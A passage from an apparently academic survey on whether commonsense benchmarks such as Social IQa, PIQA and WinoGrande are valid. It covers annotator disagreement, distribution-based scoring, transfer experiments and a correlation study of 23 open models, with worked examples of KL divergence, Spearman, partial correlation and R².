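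Almost all the models scored higher when Nguyen and colleagues counted only factual statements or only those about the physical world. People also agreed more on those statements, so the higher scores don't show that the models would have passed the human median on them. As with any general test, a model's score depends heavily on the mix of statements. Like the raters of Social IQa, these respondents agreed less about social matters than about physical ones.

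The majority also depends on who was surveyed. Nearly all the respondents lived in the United States, about 80% were white and 62% had at least a four-year degree. Customs differ between countries, as the local questions in Global PIQA show, so a survey elsewhere would produce a different majority. Researchers can run the same survey with another group, but the published ranking applies only to this one.

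Even within one country, an answer that is right for most people can be wrong for some. Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *Common Sense or Ableism?*, looked for gold answers that would be impossible or very unlikely for a person who is autistic, has long COVID or has a vision impairment. For a CommonsenseQA question about what a light breakfast before work would avoid, the gold answer is "full stomach". For someone with long COVID, which often causes digestive problems, "indigestion" may be the better choice.

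Five of the researchers, some of whom have these disabilities, annotated 300 questions from each of three tests. At least one annotator with the relevant disability flagged 17.3% of the CommonsenseQA questions, 15.3% of those from Social IQa and 14% of those from PIQA. These differences between the tests are too small to mean much. The annotators also often disagreed. For any single disability, the two annotators who had it both flagged the same question in at most 2% of a test's questions. The study is better evidence that such questions exist than of how common they are. More annotators with each disability might settle that, but a majority vote among the general public would not, because the majority would outvote the people whose experience differs.

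### Scoring against a distribution of answers

A benchmark can keep all the answers people give, instead of choosing one, and measure how closely a model matches their proportions. Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024) built a small test of this kind in *Every Answer Matters*. It has 101 questions about details missing from a sentence, such as why someone is boiling water, and 100 people answered each one in their own words.

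The researchers first group answers that mean the same thing, so that "kettle" and "teapot" can count as one. They then sort the model's answers into the same groups and compare the two sets of proportions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

Here *P*(*x*) is the share of people whose answer falls in group *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the share of the model's answers in that group. The result is 0 when the proportions match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. Here is an example with invented figures for boiling water:

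| | Making tea | Cooking | Killing germs | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Model A | 45% | 35% | 20% | 0.06 |
| Model B | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.36 |

Both models would get a multiple-choice question right if "making tea" were the gold answer. The divergence separates them because model B hardly ever gives cooking as an answer. Cheng and colleagues report that people did far better than the language models tested, though those models are now at least two years old.

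Nguyen and colleagues tried something similar with their survey. They treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would say yes, and used it to score each statement. The best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43, and GPT-4o's at 0.13. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 where people were divided. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback causes this, because it rewards a model for settling on a single preferred answer.

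They compare the 0.43 with 0.60, the correlation between the scores from two random halves of the human sample. This understates the gap, because each half has only about 11 or 12 ratings per statement. The standard correction for doubling the sample puts the reliability of the full survey at (2 × 0.60)/(1 + 0.60), or 0.75. A model whose scores matched the true proportions exactly would have a correlation of about √0.75, or 0.87, with the survey's scores.

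Scoring a model against the distribution of people's answers works best for questions that people answer differently for good reasons. If 10% of people misread a question, a model shouldn't get credit for misreading it 10% of the time. To avoid this, Cheng and colleagues put wrong answers in a separate group and discard them, but someone still has to decide which answers are wrong. The distribution also reflects only the people who answered, in this case English speakers in the United States. Researchers can at least compare a model with several populations at once, as *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) does for moral and political values, using survey answers from different countries.

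Cost is another limit. At the 15 cents per answer that Cheng and colleagues paid, collecting 100 answers to each of Social IQa's 1,954 development questions would cost about $29,000, not including the cost of grouping them. A large developer could afford this, but most benchmark designers have spent far less per question.

Kejriwal and colleagues recommend the easier step of publishing every annotator's label along with the gold answer. In *TG-CSR*, Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues (2023) released all six annotators' individual labels for the nine-area benchmark. An evaluator can use these to score the questions on which everyone agreed separately from the rest, or to check whether a model still leads when the votes are counted differently.

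## Whether a score on one test predicts performance on another

If Social IQa measures social common sense, models that do well on it should also do well on other tasks that need social common sense. This property is called criterion validity, and a benchmark can lack it even if people agree with all its gold answers. Researchers first tested for it by fine-tuning a model on one benchmark and checking whether the model improved on another. More recent studies compare many models' scores on a benchmark with their scores on separate tasks.

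### Training on Social IQa before another test

Sap and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on Social IQa and then fine-tuned it again for one of three other tests. The first, COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), has 1,000 two-option questions about causes and effects. In an example from *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019), a man has broken his toe, and the model must decide whether he got a hole in his sock or dropped a hammer on his foot. The other two tests were the 273 Winograd schemas and a larger, slightly easier set of similar sentences by Rahman and Ng. The training data for the Winograd schemas also came from Rahman and Ng's set.

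| Second test | BERT-large alone, best run | Alone, average | After Social IQa, best run | After Social IQa, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 80.8% | 75.0% | 83.4% | 80.1% |
| Winograd schemas | 67.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% | 69.6% |
| Rahman and Ng's sentences | 79.4% | 71.2% | 84.0% | 81.7% |

Sap and colleagues reported all three best results as state of the art in 2019, though the 72.5% on the Winograd schemas only equalled an earlier score. On COPA and on Rahman and Ng's sentences, the average rose about twice as much as the best result. Much of the benefit therefore came from fewer runs going badly, which can happen without the model learning anything new about people.

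To check whether the social content mattered, the researchers replaced Social IQa with SWAG, a dataset of similar size in which a model picks the next event in a scene. The COPA score was then only 76.2%, and they concluded that the social and emotional knowledge in Social IQa had helped. But Social IQa also resembles COPA in form, since both consist of direct questions about causes and effects, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the questions' subject from the effect of their form.

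COPA also has annotation artefacts. *Clever Hans* reports that RoBERTa, trained on the answers alone, chose correctly 59.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Even the word "a" was a weak clue. In 21.2% of the training questions it appeared in only one of the two answers, and that answer was right 57.5% of the time. BERT-large scored 83.9% on the test questions that the answers-only model could solve and 71.9% on the rest.

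The researchers then added a second version of every training question, with the same answers but a new premise that made the wrong answer right, so that no word favoured either answer. After training on both versions, BERT-large scored about 74.5% on both groups of test questions. It could therefore learn the task without the clues, but had used them when they were available. A gain of a few points on the original COPA could come partly from using such clues better.

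*Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) reports that RoBERTa scored 78% on COPA even when the words of each answer were in random order. The paper treats this as evidence of superficial clues. Some of the score may reflect knowledge, though, because "hammer" and "foot" suggest a broken toe in any order.

### The same first step with opposite results

Later studies tried many more pairs of tests. In *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (2020), Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on one of 11 datasets and then on one of ten target datasets, two of which were also among the 11. Starting with Social IQa made the model worse on all ten targets. In *What to Pre-Train on?* (2021), Poth, Pfeiffer and colleagues compared 42 datasets for the first round of fine-tuning, using RoBERTa-base, and found that Social IQa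 was the best for both COPA and CommonsenseQA.

| Study | Model | COPA alone | COPA after Social IQa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues | BERT-large | 75.0% | 80.1% |
| Pruksachatkun and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | 86.0% | 82.3% |
| Poth and colleagues | RoBERTa-base | 56.7% | 79.9% |

Pruksachatkun and colleagues were surprised that training first on Social IQa lowered the COPA score, because other commonsense datasets had raised it, CommonsenseQA by 8.7 points and HellaSwag by 6.7. All the figures are averages over several runs. Some of the runs that started with Social IQa never scored above chance, and the researchers kept these in the averages, so the loss may reflect unstable training more than social knowledge.

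The 23-point gain in Poth and colleagues' study is also misleading. They trained only a small set of added weights and left the rest of the model unchanged. Without training on another dataset first, this model scored little better than guessing on COPA, so almost anything that got the training started would have helped a lot. Training first on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, raised the score to 76.2%.

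### Gains without any commonsense content

Chang and Lu (2021), in *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works*, tested whether the first dataset needs to contain common sense. They removed the descriptions from HellaSwag, so the model only had to tell a real ending from three machine-written ones. They also built a similar dataset from Wikipedia sentences, using GPT-2 to write the false endings.

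Both substitutes helped RoBERTa-large on a range of second tests, including Social IQa, about as much as the full HellaSwag did. As few as 2,000 examples of HellaSwag without descriptions noticeably improved the model's WinoGrande score. A gain on a second test is therefore weak evidence that the two tests share commonsense knowledge.

The choice of first dataset still matters. When Chang and Lu replaced it with grammar judgements, or with false endings that had scrambled words, the best WinoGrande result fell by more than 3 points. They suggest that a good first dataset trains the model to summarise a text's meaning in the form the final classifier needs.

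Stronger evidence of shared content comes from Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021), in *UNICORN on RAINBOW*. They compared first training on commonsense tests with first training on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of other language tasks. For each of the six tests in Rainbow, they trained a model called T5-large on the other five and then on the test itself:

| First training | PIQA | Social IQa | WinoGrande |
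|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | 73.8% | 77.0% |
| GLUE | 80.8% | 74.3% | 77.7% |
| SuperGLUE | 80.7% | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| The other Rainbow tests | 82.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |

The advantage of training on the commonsense tests rather than on GLUE or SuperGLUE is small, but it appeared on all six tests and with every amount of training data. One explanation is that the commonsense tests, known together as Rainbow, require some of the same knowledge. Their shared multiple-choice format may also contribute. Another possibility is that T5's developers had already trained it on GLUE and SuperGLUE, so only the Rainbow questions were new to it.

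Lourie and colleagues' results with knowledge graphs suggest that the format of the training data matters. Training on ATOMIC raised the Social IQa score by 1.2 points, perhaps because Social IQa's questions come from ATOMIC, but slightly lowered the PIQA score. ConceptNet had little effect on either. If knowledge alone carried over, two such large graphs should have helped more. However, the researchers trained on the graphs and the questions at the same time, a method that had also worked less well with the question sets.

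In *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models*, Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) found that fine-tuning taught their models both the content and the structure of a task, but that the models did not generalise well to new answers.

### Trained on one test and examined on another

In all these experiments, the model was trained on the second test before being evaluated on it. Kejriwal and Shen instead fine-tuned RoBERTa on one benchmark and tested it on the others with no further training. Their five benchmarks were Social IQa, PIQA, HellaSwag, CycIC and aNLI, in which a model picks the more likely explanation of how one event led to another.

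They measured the damage as a performance loss:

loss = (accuracy after training on the same test − accuracy after training on another) / accuracy after training on the same test

A model trained on PIQA scored 75.6% on PIQA, while one trained on Social IQa scored 68.7%, a relative drop of 9%. On Social IQa, a model trained on that test scored 76.9%, while one trained on PIQA scored 51.0%, a relative drop of 34%.

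This measure makes tests with few answer options look easier to transfer to. A model that only guessed would lose 34% on PIQA but 75% on CycIC, which has five options. The table below therefore gives, in brackets, the share of the model's lead over guessing that remains when it has trained on a different test.

| Trained on | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQa | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
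| aNLI | 81.9% | 61.1% (62%) | 70.2% (79%) | 53.1% (45%) | 44.2% (40%) |
| HellaSwag | 68.1% (57%) | 83.5% | 69.9% (78%) | 51.5% (42%) | 35.1% (25%) |
| PIQA | 68.0% (56%) | 56.4% (54%) | 75.6% | 51.0% (41%) | 37.1% (28%) |
| Social IQa | 68.8% (59%) | 60.4% (61%) | 68.7% (73%) | 76.9% | 50.8% (50%) |
| CycIC | 62.8% (40%) | 49.0% (41%) | 62.8% (50%) | 49.3% (37%) | 81.1% |

Models were always less accurate on a test when they had trained on a different one. Training on a broad benchmark carried over to other tests no better than training on a narrow one, contrary to Kejriwal and Shen's prediction. They counted HellaSwag as broad and PIQA as narrow, but models trained on these two lost almost the same amount of accuracy on the other three tests.

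The corrected figures contradict the prediction more strongly. Averaged over the other four tests, the model trained on Social IQa, the narrow social test, kept 61% of the lead, the most of any model. The model trained on CycIC, the supposedly general test, kept the least, at 42%. CycIC's few question templates may be one reason for its low figure. It also had only about a fifth as many training questions as Social IQa, so the gap can't all be due to content.

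PIQA was the easiest test to transfer to, even after the correction for guessing, but this may reflect a weakness in the test. Other models kept about three-quarters of their lead on PIQA without seeing the goal, so a model that has never trained on PIQA may do well by recognising solutions that sound plausible whatever the goal is.

Some of the failures weren't due to missing knowledge. One CycIC question is whether an oven, a cargo aircraft, a bicycle, a desk or a bookcase is usually the biggest. The model trained on CycIC got it right, while the other four chose the same wrong answer. All five started as the same RoBERTa model, so it must have had the relevant knowledge in some form. The other four seem to have lacked practice with this kind of question.

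Shen and Kejriwal (2023) published a longer version of the work as *An experimental study measuring the generalization of fine‐tuned language representation models*. In a later summary, *The Generalization and Robustness of Transformer-Based Language Models on Commonsense Reasoning*, Shen (2024) noted that they had not checked whether the findings apply to GPT models. This matters because people now usually choose among finished models instead of fine-tuning one on a single benchmark, and they need to know whether the model with the better benchmark score will also be better at their task.

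### Twenty-three models and eight other tasks

In August 2026, Gevers and Daelemans examined whether a score on one commonsense test predicts performance on another. They tested 23 open-weight models from six families (Pythia, OPT, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral) with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQa and PIQA, and on a revised version of each. They also used eight downstream tasks that require everyday knowledge in the context of a story, a conversation or a sequence of events.

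Three control tests cover English grammar (BLiMP), mathematics and formal logic (part of MMLU-Redux), and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). If these predict the downstream tasks as well as the commonsense benchmarks do, the link probably comes from general ability.

The researchers compared rankings with Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the models:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

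Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take five invented models:

| Model | Rank on benchmark | Rank on task | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so *ρ* = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings would give 1, unrelated rankings about 0, and reversed rankings −1.

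Strong positive correlations mostly involved False Beliefs, which tests whether a model can tell where a character will look for something that has moved without their knowledge, and TRIP, which tests reasoning about physical states in short stories. WinoGrande's correlation with False Beliefs was 0.88. Accuracy on a sarcasm task also correlated with the benchmarks, but less consistently across measures. For Implicature, which tests understanding of what a speaker implies without saying it, several correlations were negative on one of the measures.

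The average correlations with accuracy across all eight tasks were low, from 0.28 for Social IQa to 0.38 for PIQA. WinoGrande, the only one of the four benchmarks that could be considered general, averaged 0.34. With 23 models, these differences are too small to rank the benchmarks, but they give no sign that a broader test predicts performance on a wider range of tasks.

The benchmark rankings were little help for choosing a model. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by about six places on average, which is only somewhat better than the 7.7 places expected between two random orderings of 23 models. The top three models on a benchmark also differed from the top three on a task. Even WinoGrande, which did best on this measure, had an average overlap of 0.25, where 0.2 means that the two lists share one model.

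### Removing the effect of size

A large model usually does better than a small one at most things, so two tests can correlate even if they have nothing else in common. Partial correlation estimates what would remain among models that were equal in some third respect. With one such factor, *z*, it is

*r*(*xy*·*z*) = (*r*(*xy*) − *r*(*xz*)*r*(*yz*)) / √((1 − *r*(*xz*)²)(1 − *r*(*yz*)²))

Suppose a benchmark and a task correlate at 0.80, and each correlates with model size at 0.85. Their partial correlation, controlling for size, is (0.80 − 0.7225)/(1 − 0.7225), or 0.28, so size accounts for most of the original correlation.

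Gevers and Daelemans calculated partial correlations between the tests, removing the effects of model size, model family and performance on the control tests all at once. They then corrected for the number of comparisons, because some would look significant by chance. After the correction, none of the correlations was significant, though a few were still large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP.

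This isn't evidence that the true partial correlations are zero. Adjusting for size, six families and one control score leaves about 14 degrees of freedom, so a partial correlation would have to be around 0.5 to be significant even before the correction. If one correction covered all 64 pairs of benchmark and task, a single partial correlation would have to be around 0.75. Few tests of different things correlate that strongly after adjusting for general ability. Gevers and Daelemans acknowledge that the study had limited power here.

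### Predicting an unseen family

Their other method asks a more practical question. If a new family of models appears, do its commonsense scores help to predict how it will do on a task? The researchers fitted a regression to five families and used it to predict every model in the sixth, then repeated this until each family had been left out once. They measured success by

*R*² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

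An *R*² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the regression does no better than predicting the average for every model. Suppose three unseen models score 50%, 60% and 70%. If the regression predicts 55%, 60% and 65%, the squared errors add up to 50. Predicting the average of 60% each time gives 200, so *R*² is 0.75. If the regression gets the order backwards and predicts 65%, 60% and 55%, the squared errors add up to 450 and *R*² is −1.25.

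The table gives the results for the best regression that included commonsense scores. Macro-F1 is stricter than accuracy for some tasks, because a model can't do well on it by giving the same label every time.

| Task | What the model must judge | Questions | Result for unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a character wrongly believes | About 192 | *R*² of 0.48 for accuracy, 0.27 for macro-F1 |
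| TRIP | Physical states and plausible events | About 100 | 0.45 for accuracy, 0.40 for macro-F1 |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | About 201 | 0.24 for accuracy, 0.08 for macro-F1 |
| Implicature | What a speaker implies | About 121 | Positive for macro-F1 only |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is a request | About 64 | Positive for macro-F1 only |
| TimeDial | A missing time in a conversation | 60 | Positive; accuracy only |
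| SARC7 | Sarcasm | About 100 | Negative |
| CEI | Emotion in context | 31 | Negative |

Adding commonsense scores raised the *R*² for predicting False Beliefs accuracy by 0.77, from about −0.28 to about 0.49. The gain was this large partly because model size and the control tests alone had predicted accuracy worse than a simple average. The gain for TRIP was smaller, at 0.41, but it started from just above zero.

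These results are compatible with the partial correlations, because the benchmarks can be useful for prediction even if the study is too small to show that each adds something specific to common sense. Only six families were available, so one unusual family could change the figures a lot, and the researchers treat the figures as descriptive.

False Beliefs and TRIP may also be predictable partly because they resemble the benchmarks. In both, as in WinoGrande or PIQA, a model chooses the option that fits a described situation. Gevers and Daelemans suggest this, and note that the less predictable language tasks depend more on a speaker's intentions. If the similarity lies in the format, the prediction is still useful, but it is weaker evidence about common sense.

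### Why cleaner tests predicted no better

The revised benchmarks try to fix known faults. GoldenSwag keeps about 1,500 of HellaSwag's 10,000 questions, and the filtered Social IQa keeps about 1,300 of 2,000. The revised versions of PIQA and WinoGrande reword the questions instead. Here are their average correlations with accuracy on the eight tasks:

| Original | Average correlation | Revised version | Average correlation |
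|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0.38 | PIQA-RUP | 0.37 |
| WinoGrande | 0.34 | WinoWhat | 0.25 |
| HellaSwag | 0.34 | GoldenSwag | 0.34 |
| Social IQa | 0.28 | Filtered Social IQa | 0.28 |

None of the revised tests was reliably better than its original at predicting performance on other tests. The clearest difference favoured an original, WinoGrande, whose scores had a correlation of 0.88 with scores on False Beliefs, compared with 0.35 for its reworded version, WinoWhat. Either the rewording added difficulties that have little to do with common sense, or it removed something that WinoGrande's original wording had in common with False Beliefs.

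The lack of improvement is less surprising for the filtered tests. Most good models lose a mark when the gold answer is wrong, so removing those questions raises their scores without changing their order much. Correlations between rankings can't show whether the scores have become more accurate, which matters to anyone who reads the score itself, even if it doesn't help them choose a model. For example, o1 scored 12 points higher on the cleaned Social IQa.

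### Do social tests predict social tasks?

If social and physical commonsense are separate abilities, Social IQa should predict performance on social tasks better than on physical ones, and PIQA should do the reverse. Gevers and Daelemans sorted the tasks into three groups: social and emotional, pragmatic (what speakers mean beyond their literal words), and events and physical plausibility. Overall, benchmark scores correlated less strongly with performance on matching tasks than on mismatched ones.

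That overall result is partly due to how they defined a match. They counted all four benchmarks as matching each of the three pragmatic tasks, because understanding a speaker can draw on any kind of everyday knowledge. By their description, 12 of the 19 matched pairs of original benchmarks and tasks therefore involve a pragmatic task. The benchmarks predicted these tasks poorly and sometimes in the wrong direction, which lowers the average for matched pairs whether or not social and physical abilities are separate.

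The separate results for the other two groups are fairer evidence, but they are mixed. Physical and event benchmarks showed the clearest tendency to predict their own kind of task, though not in every comparison. Social IQa predicted social tasks better than it predicted other tasks, but no better than the other benchmarks did. The pronoun questions in WinoGrande predicted performance on False Beliefs, a social task, very well, as did the mathematics and logic questions in MMLU-Redux.

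The close agreement among the four original benchmarks is more telling. Their average correlation was about 0.92 when converted back from the scale used for averaging. The models ranked in almost the same order whether the questions tested social or physical knowledge. For these 23 models, a Social IQa score predicts the PIQA ranking nearly as well as a second test of physical knowledge could.

The scoring may account for some of this agreement. Every test scored each answer option separately by log-likelihood, so a model that generally assigns probabilities well would score higher on all of them. This method is also a poor fit for Social IQa. Showing the models all the options together might have changed their ranking and improved predictions of performance on the social tasks.

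### How much 23 models can show

The downstream sets are small because the researchers removed ambiguous and unnatural questions. CEI has 31 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. If the models' true abilities on CEI had a standard deviation of 10 points, even a perfect predictor of ability would correlate with the measured scores at about 0.74. Under the same assumptions, the correlation for False Beliefs, which has 192 questions, would be about 0.94.

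This could explain some of the failure on CEI, but not the whole pattern. The benchmarks predicted performance on TRIP well and on Presupposition only modestly, even though Presupposition had the most questions, twice as many as TRIP.

Testing only a few models also makes the correlation uncertain. With 23 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7. The real uncertainty is greater because models from one family share much of their design and training data. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, warn about the same lack of independence in their study of more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, many of which are modified copies of a few originals.

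All 23 models came out between 2022 and 2024, and the strongest are far behind current ones. The mix of very small and fairly large models probably makes the benchmarks agree more than they would among models of similar ability. Leading models may now all score so high that the remaining differences come mostly from chance and faulty questions, which would make the benchmarks even less useful for choosing between them. The study couldn't include most of today's leading models because its scoring method requires access to the probabilities a model assigns to each option.

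### Whether correlations reveal what models know

Very different tests often rank models similarly. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports positive correlations between every pair of benchmarks it compares, including HellaSwag, WinoGrande and tests of mathematics and programming. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores across ten benchmarks and 156 models. Models with more computing power and better data tend to improve at both mathematics and programming, so scores on the two can be correlated even though they require different knowledge.

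The same reasoning applies to social and physical knowledge. If five models knew 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% of the social facts in one list, and the same shares of the physical facts in another, their scores on the two tests would correlate perfectly even though no fact appeared in both lists. Correlation across models shows whether two abilities vary together, not whether they draw on the same knowledge, so we can't infer the content of common sense from Gevers and Daelemans's results.

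Researchers borrowed these methods from the study of human intelligence, though *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the comparison between models and human test-takers as mathematical, not cognitive. Human test-takers have different upbringings, schooling and interests, whereas language models learn from much the same web text, which covers people and objects together. Social and physical knowledge may therefore be separable in principle but rarely vary independently across models.

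When models do differ, correlations between their scores can separate abilities. Using the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds three factors, and a single factor explains only 47% of the variation. How strictly a model refuses requests is almost unrelated to another factor, which includes a test of truthfulness. This may be because developers make different choices about refusals. Hardy and colleagues also found that a general factor plus a separate one for each benchmark fitted their data well, so a test can measure something specific in addition to general ability. This could be a distinct kind of knowledge, or only an effect of the benchmark's format and artefacts.

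The results therefore suggest only that users can't reliably predict from the specialised labels which models will be better at social tasks and which at physical ones, at least among open models of this generation. They don't show whether models store or use the two kinds of knowledge separately. Testing that would require changing one kind while leaving the other alone. For example, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same text, except with far fewer descriptions of household objects for one copy. If that copy scored lower than the other on PIQA but not on Social IQa, this would show that the tests measure different knowledge, however closely their scores correlate across ordinary models.
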